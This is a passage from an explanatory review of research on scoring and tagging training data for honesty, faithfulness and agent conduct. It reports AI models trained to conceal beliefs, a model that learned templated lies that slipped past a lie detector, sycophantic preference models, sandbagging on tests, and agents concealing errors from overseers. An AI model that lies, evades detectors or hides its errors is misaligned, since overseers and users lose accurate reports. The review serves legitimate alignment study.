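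A model might learn a broader idea of deceit from the blatant cases and apply it to the subtle ones, and Dearnaley allows for some generalisation of this kind. In this example, though, training would discourage it, because nine out of ten subtle lies carry the good tag and a model that associated them with the bad tag would make worse predictions. A stricter threshold would help only if the labeller's scores ranked subtle lies below honest sentences, as toxicity scores rank abuse below civil text.

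Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a labeller's usefulness here. This labeller is right about 94.6% of the time, but calling every sentence honest would be right 98% of the time and teach the model nothing. Loconte and colleagues found a similar pattern in real classifiers. When nine-tenths of the texts belonged to one class, average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that always guessing that class would achieve. A developer would learn more from the share of each kind of deceit that the labeller misses, but measuring that requires knowing which sentences are lies.

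About 77% of the sentences under the bad tag are honest. If these false alarms were mostly confessions, crime stories and articles about fraud, the good tag would also steer the model away from those subjects. A labeller that was right 74.4% of the time on both honest and deceptive sentences would still reduce deception under the good tag to about 0.70%. But it would flag a quarter of all honest text, and 94% of the sentences under the bad tag would be honest.

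### From human deceit to a model's own

Dearnaley limits his claim to deceit that a model learned from people or can recognise as similar to human deceit. He doubts that the method would fully cover superhuman agents that invent new kinds of misconduct. The method could miss some deceit well before models are superhuman, because a model can lie about matters that human authors rarely write about, such as whether it is deliberately failing a test.

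In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something and checked that their written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One was trained to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating her words into French, but when she asked about her gender, it said it had no information. The same reply would be honest from an ordinary model, so a labeller that read only the replies could not tell the honest one from the deceptive one.

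Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors that use more information than the reply alone. Three used the model's internal activations or the probabilities it gave to its answers. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. None of the models had been trained to evade the detectors.

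The experiment compares two ways of making language models lie and does not test whether detection transfers from human deceit to a model's. Still, detection transferred badly between the two kinds of lying, even with access to the models' internals. A tag learned from human text would have to transfer across a larger difference with less information.

### Can a preference model do the scoring?

Many developers already have a preference model, which they could use instead of building a deception labeller. But people sometimes prefer a pleasing or persuasive answer to a correct one. Researchers call the resulting habit in language models *sycophancy*, which includes agreeing with users when they are wrong.

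*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

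A developer who used such scores to assign tags would tag some persuasive errors as good and some blunt corrections as bad. Reinforcement learning can do more damage with the same scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons can produce a biased preference model, and how training on that model strengthens the bias.

More recent evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than Sharma's results might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest when the user was right. These results do not contradict the findings about Claude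 2, because they concern human choices and not the preference models trained on them.

The results differed sharply between datasets, which the averages don't show. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers were 23.4 points more agreeable in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries, they were 2.3 points less agreeable. A preference model could therefore reward or penalise the same flattering answer, depending on whose choices it was trained on.

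Replacing human choices with written instructions for a judge model may not solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using judges told either to emphasise or to suppress each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

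## What happened when truthfulness and honesty were given a score?

Text seldom shows what its writer believed, so most researchers who wanted to score truthfulness scored something easier. Some checked whether a text agreed with a source document, and others checked whether it agreed with known facts. The earliest of these experiments used tags much like the ones for toxicity.

### Agreement with a source

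A text is *faithful* to a source if the source supports everything in it. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) used WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. Earlier research had found that 62% of these sentences contain information missing from the table. A model trained on them therefore learns to add details that aren't in the table and may be false.

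Fillippova scored each training sentence in two ways. The simpler score is the share of its words that don't appear in the table:

1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

Here W_y is the set of words in the sentence and W_x is the set of words in the table. The other score compares two models of the same design, one given the table and one given only the sentence so far. Suppose the table lists a profession but no nationality, and the sentence describes "a French writer". The model with the table gives "writer" a high probability and "French" a very low one, while the model without it gives some probability to any nationality. The score is the share of tokens that the model with the table fails to predict and that are more likely under the model without it.

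She then divided the examples into five equal groups by score, put a tag for the group in front of each table, and generated text using the tag for the least unsupported content. Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% with the word-overlap tag and 66% with the two-model tag. The tagged sentences were at least as fluent. Sentences can become more faithful by including less information, but those generated with the two-model tag covered an average of 4.5 table cells, the same as without tags, and those with the word-overlap tag covered 4.3.

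Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to conversation in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. Their data came from crowdworkers who chatted with the help of Wikipedia passages but often strayed from them. About 44% of the replies used the first person, and a classifier labeled only 23% as following from the passage.

Each reply got three tags. One recorded whether it contained words such as "I", one whether a low, medium or high share of its words came from the passage, and one whether the classifier judged that the passage implied it. Human raters scored replies from T5, a pretrained language model, on a scale of 1 to 5. With the tags, faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. When Rashkin and colleagues instead left out the tags and generated up to ten replies until one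 passed all three checks, faithfulness rose only to 4.14.

These scores can miss false answers. One user asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name. The passage credited Michael Boehm, but a tagged GPT-2 model replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Most of the words in that reply come from the passage, but the answer is false. Dropping the word "not" from a reply also barely changes the word overlap.

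Both studies compared tagging with training on only the cleanest examples, with different results. When Fillippova kept the cleanest fifth of her data, an automatic measure of how much relevant content the sentences included fell from 42.0 to 37.7, compared with 40.9 with word-overlap tags. Rashkin and colleagues kept about 12,000 of some 74,000 replies, and T5 did about as well as it did with tags. On familiar topics, the classifier rated 91.9% of the filtered model's replies as implied by the passage, compared with 89.0% for the tagged model. T5 had probably already learned how to write in pretraining, whereas Fillippova's model had to learn this from the examples that remained. If so, tags have the clearest advantage over filtering when a model still has a lot to learn from the flawed text, as in pretraining.

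These tags, sometimes called *faithfulness codes*, work because the labeller and the model both have access to the source. Later work improved the scoring. For example, *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) replaced word counts with a score from a neural network. But a reply that is faithful to a false document is also false, and comparing the two won't reveal the error.

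*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) addresses this problem by labelling the source documents for credibility instead of labelling the reply. Adding these labels to prompts had little effect on models like ChatGPT, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on about 15,000 examples to use the labels. The method helps only if someone already knows which documents are credible.

### A token for honesty

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to respond to separate prompt tokens for honesty and helpfulness, such as "Honesty: 5" and "Helpfulness: 3". The honesty and helpfulness labels were GPT-4's ratings of responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For harmlessness, they used human comparisons and GPT-4's verdicts on responses to 3,000 harmful instructions. SteerLM, a 2023 method they cite as similar, also conditions a model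 on several attributes.

The chat model went through two training stages after pretraining. The tagging stage used 114,000 examples. About 60,000 were general conversations, added to help the model handle longer dialogues better. The rest were for conditional training, in which the model learned to predict each response from a prompt that included one or more of the response's ratings.

The comparison stage used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary DPO, the model trains on pairs of responses, and each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Guo and colleagues let the tokens determine which response is preferred. They gave each response a value

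R = Σᵢ ωᵢ gᵢ

where i runs over helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and ωᵢ is the weight of each. If the prompt sets a level cᵢ for an objective, then gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ|, where pᵢ is the response's rating and λᵢ is another weight. Otherwise gᵢ is simply pᵢ. A response therefore loses value for missing a requested level and gains value for scoring well on everything else.

Take two invented responses. A has a rating of 5 for honesty and 4 for helpfulness, and B has 2 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness. With λ at 0.5 and equal weights ω, which can be left out of the comparison, the values are:

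| Token in the prompt | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 | −1.5 + 5 = 3.5 | A |
| Honesty: 2 | −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | B |

The preference reverses when the token changes, so the model has to use the token to fit the data. Under a low honesty token, training favours the response with the lower honesty rating.

GPT-4 then scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on one benchmark for each objective. The table includes Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO that trains on the objectives one after another without tokens.

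| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Tokens, with Helpfulness: 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Tokens, with Honesty: 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Tokens, with Harmlessness: 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Tokens, with a different one for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

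The paper presents the last row as its main result, but no single setting of the model produced it. The row combines the scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each measured under its own token. A developer could match it only by knowing which kind of prompt each user would send. With one fixed token, the best average is 6.71, the same as for Curry-DPO.

The table of results doesn't include a natural solution, setting all three tokens to 5, but Guo and colleagues give one example of it. Asked how to hide money from the police, the model gave practical tips with the helpfulness and honesty tokens at 5. With the harmlessness token added, it warned against hiding the money and suggested legal ways to protect wealth.

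The gain in honesty over supervised fine-tuning is also modest, at 0.46 points. Mistral's own chat version of the same model scored 8.86 without any tokens, but it was trained on different data, so the comparison is rough.

### More control, but mostly downwards

A separate experiment shows what each training stage contributed. Guo and colleagues measured honesty at every level of the token, after different kinds of training:

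| Training | Honesty: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging stage only | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 8.26 | 8.54 |
| Tagging stage, then ordinary DPO | 8.30 | 8.07 | 8.50 | 8.56 | 8.78 |
| Tagging stage, then comparisons that depend on the token | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |

With the tagging stage alone, moving the token from 1 to 5 raised the score by only half a point. Adding the token-dependent comparisons widened the gap to 3.4 points, but almost entirely by lowering the scores at the low settings. With the token at 5, the model scored about the same as ordinary DPO (8.80 against 8.78). It had mainly learned to give worse answers when the token was low, which is of little use to a developer who would always set it to 5.

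It is also doubtful that the score measures honesty. The benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, uses questions on subjects such as finance and medicine to test for *hallucination*, meaning fabricated or incorrect content. The published 1-to-5 rubric compares a response's confidence with its correctness. A confident, correct answer gets 5, "I don't know" gets 3, and a confident but entirely wrong answer gets 1.

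The rubric would therefore give the lowest mark to a confident but honest mistake, and could give the highest to a true statement that the model disbelieves. It can also reward bluffing. A confident guess with probability q of being right scores an average of 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than the 3 points for admitting ignorance whenever q is above one half.

GPT-4 sometimes confused honesty with harmlessness as well. In the example about hiding money, it criticised the response for not refusing to answer when it was supposed to be commenting on honesty. The rubric may also help explain why the harmlessness token lowered the honesty score to 6.37, since a model that declines more questions would get more 3s.

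GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation is circular in the same way as the toxicity studies. Human annotators gave the best model 8.55 for honesty, close to GPT-4's 8.66, so the grades probably don't just reflect GPT-4's quirks. Even with that agreement, the test measured accuracy rather than lying.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closer to scoring honesty itself. They used a lie detector in post-training, rather than tags, to influence which of two answers a chat model learned to prefer.

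Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background includes a log of an app recommending unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks about unusual events, the deceptive answer is that there were none and that usage is up by 12%. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it. Because the model is given the relevant facts, it is hard to attribute a false denial to ignorance.

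The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on true labels for 5% of the data. Simulated human labellers then compared the answers in the rest of the data. They chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, on the assumption that people often like a deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception. They chose a detected lie 5% of the time according to the paper, though its scores and formula imply about 12%. The most rewarding policy was therefore to lie without being detected.

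Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices with ordinary DPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws several answers to each question from the model and scores them with a reward model trained on the labellers' choices. Three of the resulting models show how much the method and the detector mattered:

| Training method | Lies that the detector caught | Lies in the trained model's answers |
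|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained model shifted abruptly from honesty to evasion, lying in more than 85% of its answers once the detector caught fewer than roughly three-quarters of lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The likely reason is that GRPO trains a model on answers it generates itself. When one of those answers is a lie that the detector misses, the reward model scores it highly and the update makes similar lies more common. DPO trains the model only on answers that someone else wrote, so the model has little chance to learn which wordings get past the detector.

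A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept models trained with GRPO honest, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, these lies all followed a template that began with a note about responding cautiously and then cited vague "initial reports". The detector apparently missed them because of this odd phrasing.

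In this respect, a preference tag should behave more like DPO than like GRPO, because the labeller scores a fixed set of texts before training and never scores lies that the model generates during training. Half of the answers in this dataset are lies. For a rough estimate of what a tag might achieve, suppose every answer that the detector passes gets the good tag, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If the detector catches 82% of lies, about 15% of the answers with the good tag are lies (0.18/1.18). The share is about 5% if it catches 95%, and about 30% if it catches 57%.

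A model that reproduced these proportions would lie far less with the weak detector than the GRPO model did. This is a calculated estimate, because Cundy and Gleave didn't train a tagged model. It also assumes the detector works as well on the training text as it did on DolusChat, but the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested transferred badly.

### Scoring facts during pretraining

None of the experiments so far changed general pretraining, though researchers had ways to score truthfulness that they might have used there. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two, one that checks claims against reference texts and one that uses the model's own confidence. But the researchers used the scores to rank pairs of responses for DPO, after pretraining.

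In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used a factuality score at an earlier stage, while they continued pretraining a Llama 2 model of 1.4 billion parameters. At each step, the model read the beginning of a document and wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each continuation with the human author's text and gave it 1 point if it found no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The researchers added a score for general quality, then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring continuation over its lowest-scoring one.

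The model's average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same corpus. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used in training, also graded some of these tests. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions that needs no judge. Scores there rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other. The model became more accurate, but probably by less than the average suggests.

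The judge also had instructions to assume that the human author's text was accurate, although it could draw on general knowledge too. If the original document repeated a myth, the judge might count a continuation that corrected it as a hallucination. On obscure subjects, where the judge has little general knowledge to draw on, the score would measure agreement with the corpus more than truth.

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) used a database of known facts instead of a judge. They argue that many errors come from imbalance in the corpus. If one brand's red shoes appear in the corpus a thousand times as often as another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn to answer "red" for both.

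The method finds the wrong answers to which a model assigns the highest probability, then trains the model to prefer the correct answer while also training on that answer in the ordinary way. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 16.3% to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary continued training. The method works only for questions with a known answer, and it improves accuracy, not honesty.

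Both experiments used the score to choose between answers and put no label in the text. Both started with a pretrained model. Tan and colleagues did train some models from scratch, but only for safety. A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no pretraining run that tagged text for truth, factuality or honesty, but it could have missed one.

Some pretraining tags carry indirect information about accuracy. Cui and colleagues included accuracy in their document grades but merged it with four other ratings. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting a document's web address before its text sped up pretraining by as much as a third. After this training, adding a suitable address to the prompt could improve the model's answers and reduce harmful ones. An address can be a clue to reliability, since an encyclopaedia tends to be more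 accurate than a gossip forum, but every sentence from a site gets the same label, including the mistakes.

Explicit quality scores have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training but scores for educational quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores helped too if they were fine-grained enough. These studies measured learning speed and general ability, so they don't show whether a quality tag makes a model more truthful.

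### Would a model learn what a truth tag means?

The closest thing to a truth tag comes from a fine-tuning experiment. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on data that included definitions linking aliases to real entities. Each definition began with one of two random six-character strings. Definitions with one string agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while definitions with the other did not.

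The model then trained on new definitions, and it learned more from those with the reliable string. The researchers interpreted this to mean that it had learned to treat the two strings roughly as "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false". Unlike the toxicity tags, which affect what a model writes, these tags also affected what the model learned from the text that followed.

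*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives reason for caution. Researchers trained models on documents containing false claims, and added either a short notice that the document was false or a longer one that listed the false claims. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but they still came to treat the claims as true. One possible explanation for the difference is that the model trained with random strings had seen many cases where a string predicted whether a definition would help it answer a question, whereas a disclaimer may have no such history. A truth tag might therefore need to appear alongside many facts that the model can check against other text.

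Some evidence also suggests that a truth tag could generalise. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors share recognisable features, and that a model learns to represent them as a kind of character, or persona. In support of this, it reports that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated topics. A truth tag could work the same way, by pointing the model to a persona it already represents. But the model might then learn to imitate how reliable authors write, which a skilled liar can also do.

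### Which results concern honesty?

Most of these experiments improved something other than honesty:

| Experiment | What the score measured | How training used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fillippova | Faithfulness to a table | Tags |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Faithfulness to a passage | Tags |
| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy, and whether confidence matched it | Tags, then comparisons |
| Tan and colleagues | Accuracy, judged partly by agreement with human text | Comparisons |
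| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy | Comparisons |
| Cundy and Gleave | Honesty, where the context contains the truth | Comparisons |

Even the lie-detector experiment covers only some lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls a knowing falsehood *contextual* if the transcript alone is enough to establish it, and *introspective* if one also has to know something about the model, such as what it learned in training. A lie about a well-known fact falls in between, because nearly any model can be assumed to know the fact. The lies in DolusChat are contextual, so another language model could grade them by reading the conversation, and it reached 91% agreement with human labels.

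Introspective lies are harder to score, and they include some of the lies that matter most for safety, such as a model's false claim that it tried its best on a test. Scoring them would require something like the neutral questions Ren and colleagues used. A labeller could ask a model such questions about text it writes during training.

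## Can a score steer an agent through many steps?

A labeller can read a complete sentence, but the effects of an agent's action may not appear until many steps later. An agent might edit a configuration file in its third step and find in its fortieth that the edit broke a payment system. The simplest way to tag such work is to wait until the task ends, score the whole trajectory, and train the model to predict every action given that score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *return conditioning*. They have studied it mostly in games and simulations and know a good deal about when it fails.

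### Requesting a high reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and the total over a run is its *return*. Most methods learn to predict the return that an action will lead to, or adjust the agent's behaviour to increase it. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the agent the return as an input instead. The agent uses ordinary supervised learning on past runs to learn which actions went with which returns. Its user then commands it to get a lot of reward within a certain time. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a practical algorithm that beat some traditional methods on some tasks.

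*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea using the kind of network that language models use. The model takes the desired return and the states and actions so far, and predicts the next action. On Atari games and several other tasks, it matched or exceeded the leading methods of the time for learning from recorded data.

For each recorded trajectory τ with return g(τ), training maximises

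Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g(τ))

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent took, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. This is conditional training with a number for a tag and actions in place of words. At the start of a new task, the developer requests a high return, and usually subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the model learns

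π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took action a in situation s, and P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed when they did.

The formula has the same form as the one for the good tag. But while a sentence passes or fails on its own, the return usually depends on later actions and events as well as the action being tagged. So a careless action gets the good tag if the run succeeds anyway, and a careful one gets the bad tag if the run fails.

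*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which training on successful runs barely improves an agent. Two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agents choose each equally often. Training on the successful runs raises the share of the better action from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo proves that, in general, the relative improvement at each step depends on how much the choice of action changes the chance of success. If skipping one check in a fifty-step task rarely ruins the result, a success tag will do little to make an agent check its work.

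### Rewarding luck

Return conditioning can also make an agent worse. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always returns 5, or a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. Every recorded run with a return of 10 was a gamble, so a model that has learned the formula above will gamble every time it is asked for 10. Its average return will be 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. If the recorded agents chose between the two actions at random, their average return was −1.5.

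More data wouldn't help, because the model predicts what an agent probably did in a run that ended with 10, whereas the developer wants to know which action leads to a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a similar game. One action always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When asked for a return of 1, the model takes the second action in a third of its runs, so its average return is −0.17.

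In the invented example, the developer could get the safe action by asking for 5, but would have to know that 5 is the best return an agent can reliably achieve. Sometimes no requested return makes the model reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case where the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the recorded agents chose the good action in only 10% of runs. Successes from the good action then make up 9% of all runs, and so do successes from the bad one. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action equally often and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and 90% if it always chose the good action.

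This difficulty hardly arises with toxicity. As Russo points out, when a language model writes a token, the only effect is to add that token to the text, so a sequence that was civil once will be civil again. An agent's actions have less predictable results, because websites change and programs fail. Even a conversation is unpredictable in this way, since different people can answer the same question differently.

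### When the method works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned agent comes close to the return requested if three conditions hold. Enough recorded runs must have achieved that return, actions must have nearly predictable results, and the developer must reduce the request by each reward received. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average shortfall is at most

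ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest chance of an unexpected result at any step, α is the smallest share of runs that achieved the requested return from any starting point, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is ever unexpected, the shortfall is zero.

The H² term makes the guarantee much weaker for long tasks. Suppose one step in a thousand has an unexpected result and a tenth of the runs achieved the requested return. Over 20 steps, the bound allows a shortfall of 4.8 out of a maximum return of 20. Over 100 steps, it allows a shortfall of 120 when the maximum return is only 100, so it guarantees nothing. Real agents may do far better than this worst case, though Brandfonbrener and colleagues found problems where the bound is nearly exact.

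Long tasks also make good examples scarce. If an agent has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps, about one run in a million is correct throughout, so a model asked for a perfect run has almost no examples to learn from. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions can combine the good opening of one run with the good ending of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with infinite data.

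Russo is more optimistic because he asks whether the method improves on the recorded agents, rather than whether it finds the best possible behaviour. He proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. This result covers the case above in which the success rate rose from 18% to 50%. It doesn't cover the gamble, because the developer wanted a high average but requested a 10, which treats a steady 5 as a failure.

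### Repairs

Russo's remedy is to label runs as successes at random, with a probability proportional to their return. In the gambling example, rescaling the returns to between 0 and 1 turns 10 into 1, 5 into 0.75 and −10 into 0. Safe runs then get the success label 75% of the time and gambles 10% of the time. If the recorded agents chose equally between the two, a model conditioned on this label takes the safe action in 88% of its runs (0.75/0.85) and earns about 3.5 on average. Repeating the process on new runs from that model would cut gambling to below 2%.

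A threshold can work better than random labels if the developer chooses it well. Russo simulated 100 options. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold favoured the reliable option more strongly than random labels did. An even higher threshold favoured the volatile options because they were more likely to exceed it, and performance fell below that of the original behaviour.

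Paster and colleagues change the tag so that it no longer reflects luck. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into clusters and replaces each run's return with its cluster's average. One network assigns the clusters, and another predicts how the environment will respond to each action. Training penalises the first network if its clusters improve the second's predictions, so the clusters come to reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck. In the gambling example, safe runs would be tagged 5 and all gambles −8, and a developer could request 5, the highest tag available.

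They tested this on three tasks with chance built in, scaled so that 1.0 is the best possible average:

| Task | Conditioning on return | Conditioning on cluster average | CQL, a value-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The results are strong, but they come from small games with simple rules. The method relies on a network that models how the environment responds, which is much harder to build for an agent on the open web.

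### When the overseer is the source of the score

Removing luck from the score helps only if the score measures the right thing. Suppose that agents who make an error disclose it in 90% of cases and conceal it in 10%. Their overseers are satisfied with 60% of the runs that disclose an error and 90% of those that conceal one, since a report without problems is more pleasant to read. If developers tag runs by satisfaction, concealment makes up

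0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09/0.63

or about 14% of the runs with the good tag. A model conditioned on that tag will conceal errors more often than the agents it learned from.

The increase from 10% to 14% is small, but it can accumulate. Developers often collect new runs from their latest model and train on those. If they tag each new batch in the same way and the overseers don't change, the ratio of concealment to disclosure grows by half in every round:

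| Rounds of tagging | Errors concealed | Overseers satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 14% | 64% |
| 2 | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 6 | 56% | 77% |

Satisfaction rises in every round, as Russo's theorem predicts, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the training was working.

ESPER's repair would make this problem worse. Averaging over similar runs would give disclosure a score of 0.6 and concealment a score of 0.9, so a model asked for 0.9 would conceal every error. Without the repair, luck in the overseers' reactions gave many of the runs that disclosed errors a good tag, which limited the damage.

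### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

The alternative is to tag each action on its merits, much as Korbak and colleagues tagged each sentence. In the oversight example, a labeller would read the log and check whether the agent's report mentions the error. If the labeller gives the good tag to every report that discloses the error and to one in five that conceal it, concealment falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%, of the reports with that tag. Even a quite inaccurate labeller can help, provided that it gives the good tag to concealment less often than to disclosure, which tagging by the overseers' satisfaction did not do.

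Some dishonesty is also easier to detect in an agent's log than in web text. If a test failed on the agent's screen but the agent reported that all tests passed, the labeller has both the evidence and the false statement, but can't be sure that the agent noticed the failure.

How the developer scores an action matters as much as the decision to score it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) mentions two ways to build models that score intermediate steps. One uses annotations of each step. The other uses Monte Carlo estimates, which are typically made by continuing the task many times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. Monte Carlo estimates average out luck and show which step caused a failure, but they still measure outcomes. If success is defined as satisfaction, concealment would score 0.9 and disclosure 0.6. To reduce concealment, the labeller has to apply a standard of conduct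 that doesn't depend on how the overseer reacts.

But such a standard requires someone to decide in advance what good conduct is, and an agent can follow every rule and still fail at its task. Some actions are harmful only in combination. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the list to a stranger is not, so the labeller needs to see earlier steps as well as the current one. Corrigibility is even harder to label, because most trajectories contain no attempt to correct the agent or shut it down.

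### Success tags on language-model agents

Experiments on language-model agents have mostly used a simpler label, success or failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning From Failure*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 attempt school mathematics problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They then added a sentence to each question, asking for a correct solution if the run's final answer was right and an incorrect one if it was wrong. They fine-tuned two Llama 2 chat models on these runs and tested them with the sentence asking for a correct solution.

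Developers usually throw failed runs away, so the experiment needed two comparisons, one with a model trained only on successes and one with a model that also saw the failures but without the added sentence. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model size and successful runs | Successes only | Failures added, unmarked | Failures added, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 2,000 runs | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
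| 7 billion, 5,000 runs | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13 billion, 2,000 runs | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13 billion, 5,000 runs | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Marking the failures always helped, but only by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over leaving them unmarked. The largest gain, 8.7 points for the small model with 2,000 successes, came mostly from the extra data. A failed run usually contains many sensible steps, and a model with few examples can learn from those even when the run isn't marked as a failure.

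The tags didn't fully protect the model from bad examples. When Wang and colleagues combined 2,000 successes with failures from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, the score fell to 52.7%, below the 55.9% without any failures. Poor examples can do harm even with the right tag because good and bad text change the same parameters in a real network. In the ideal formula, text under the bad tag has no effect on what a model writes under the good one.

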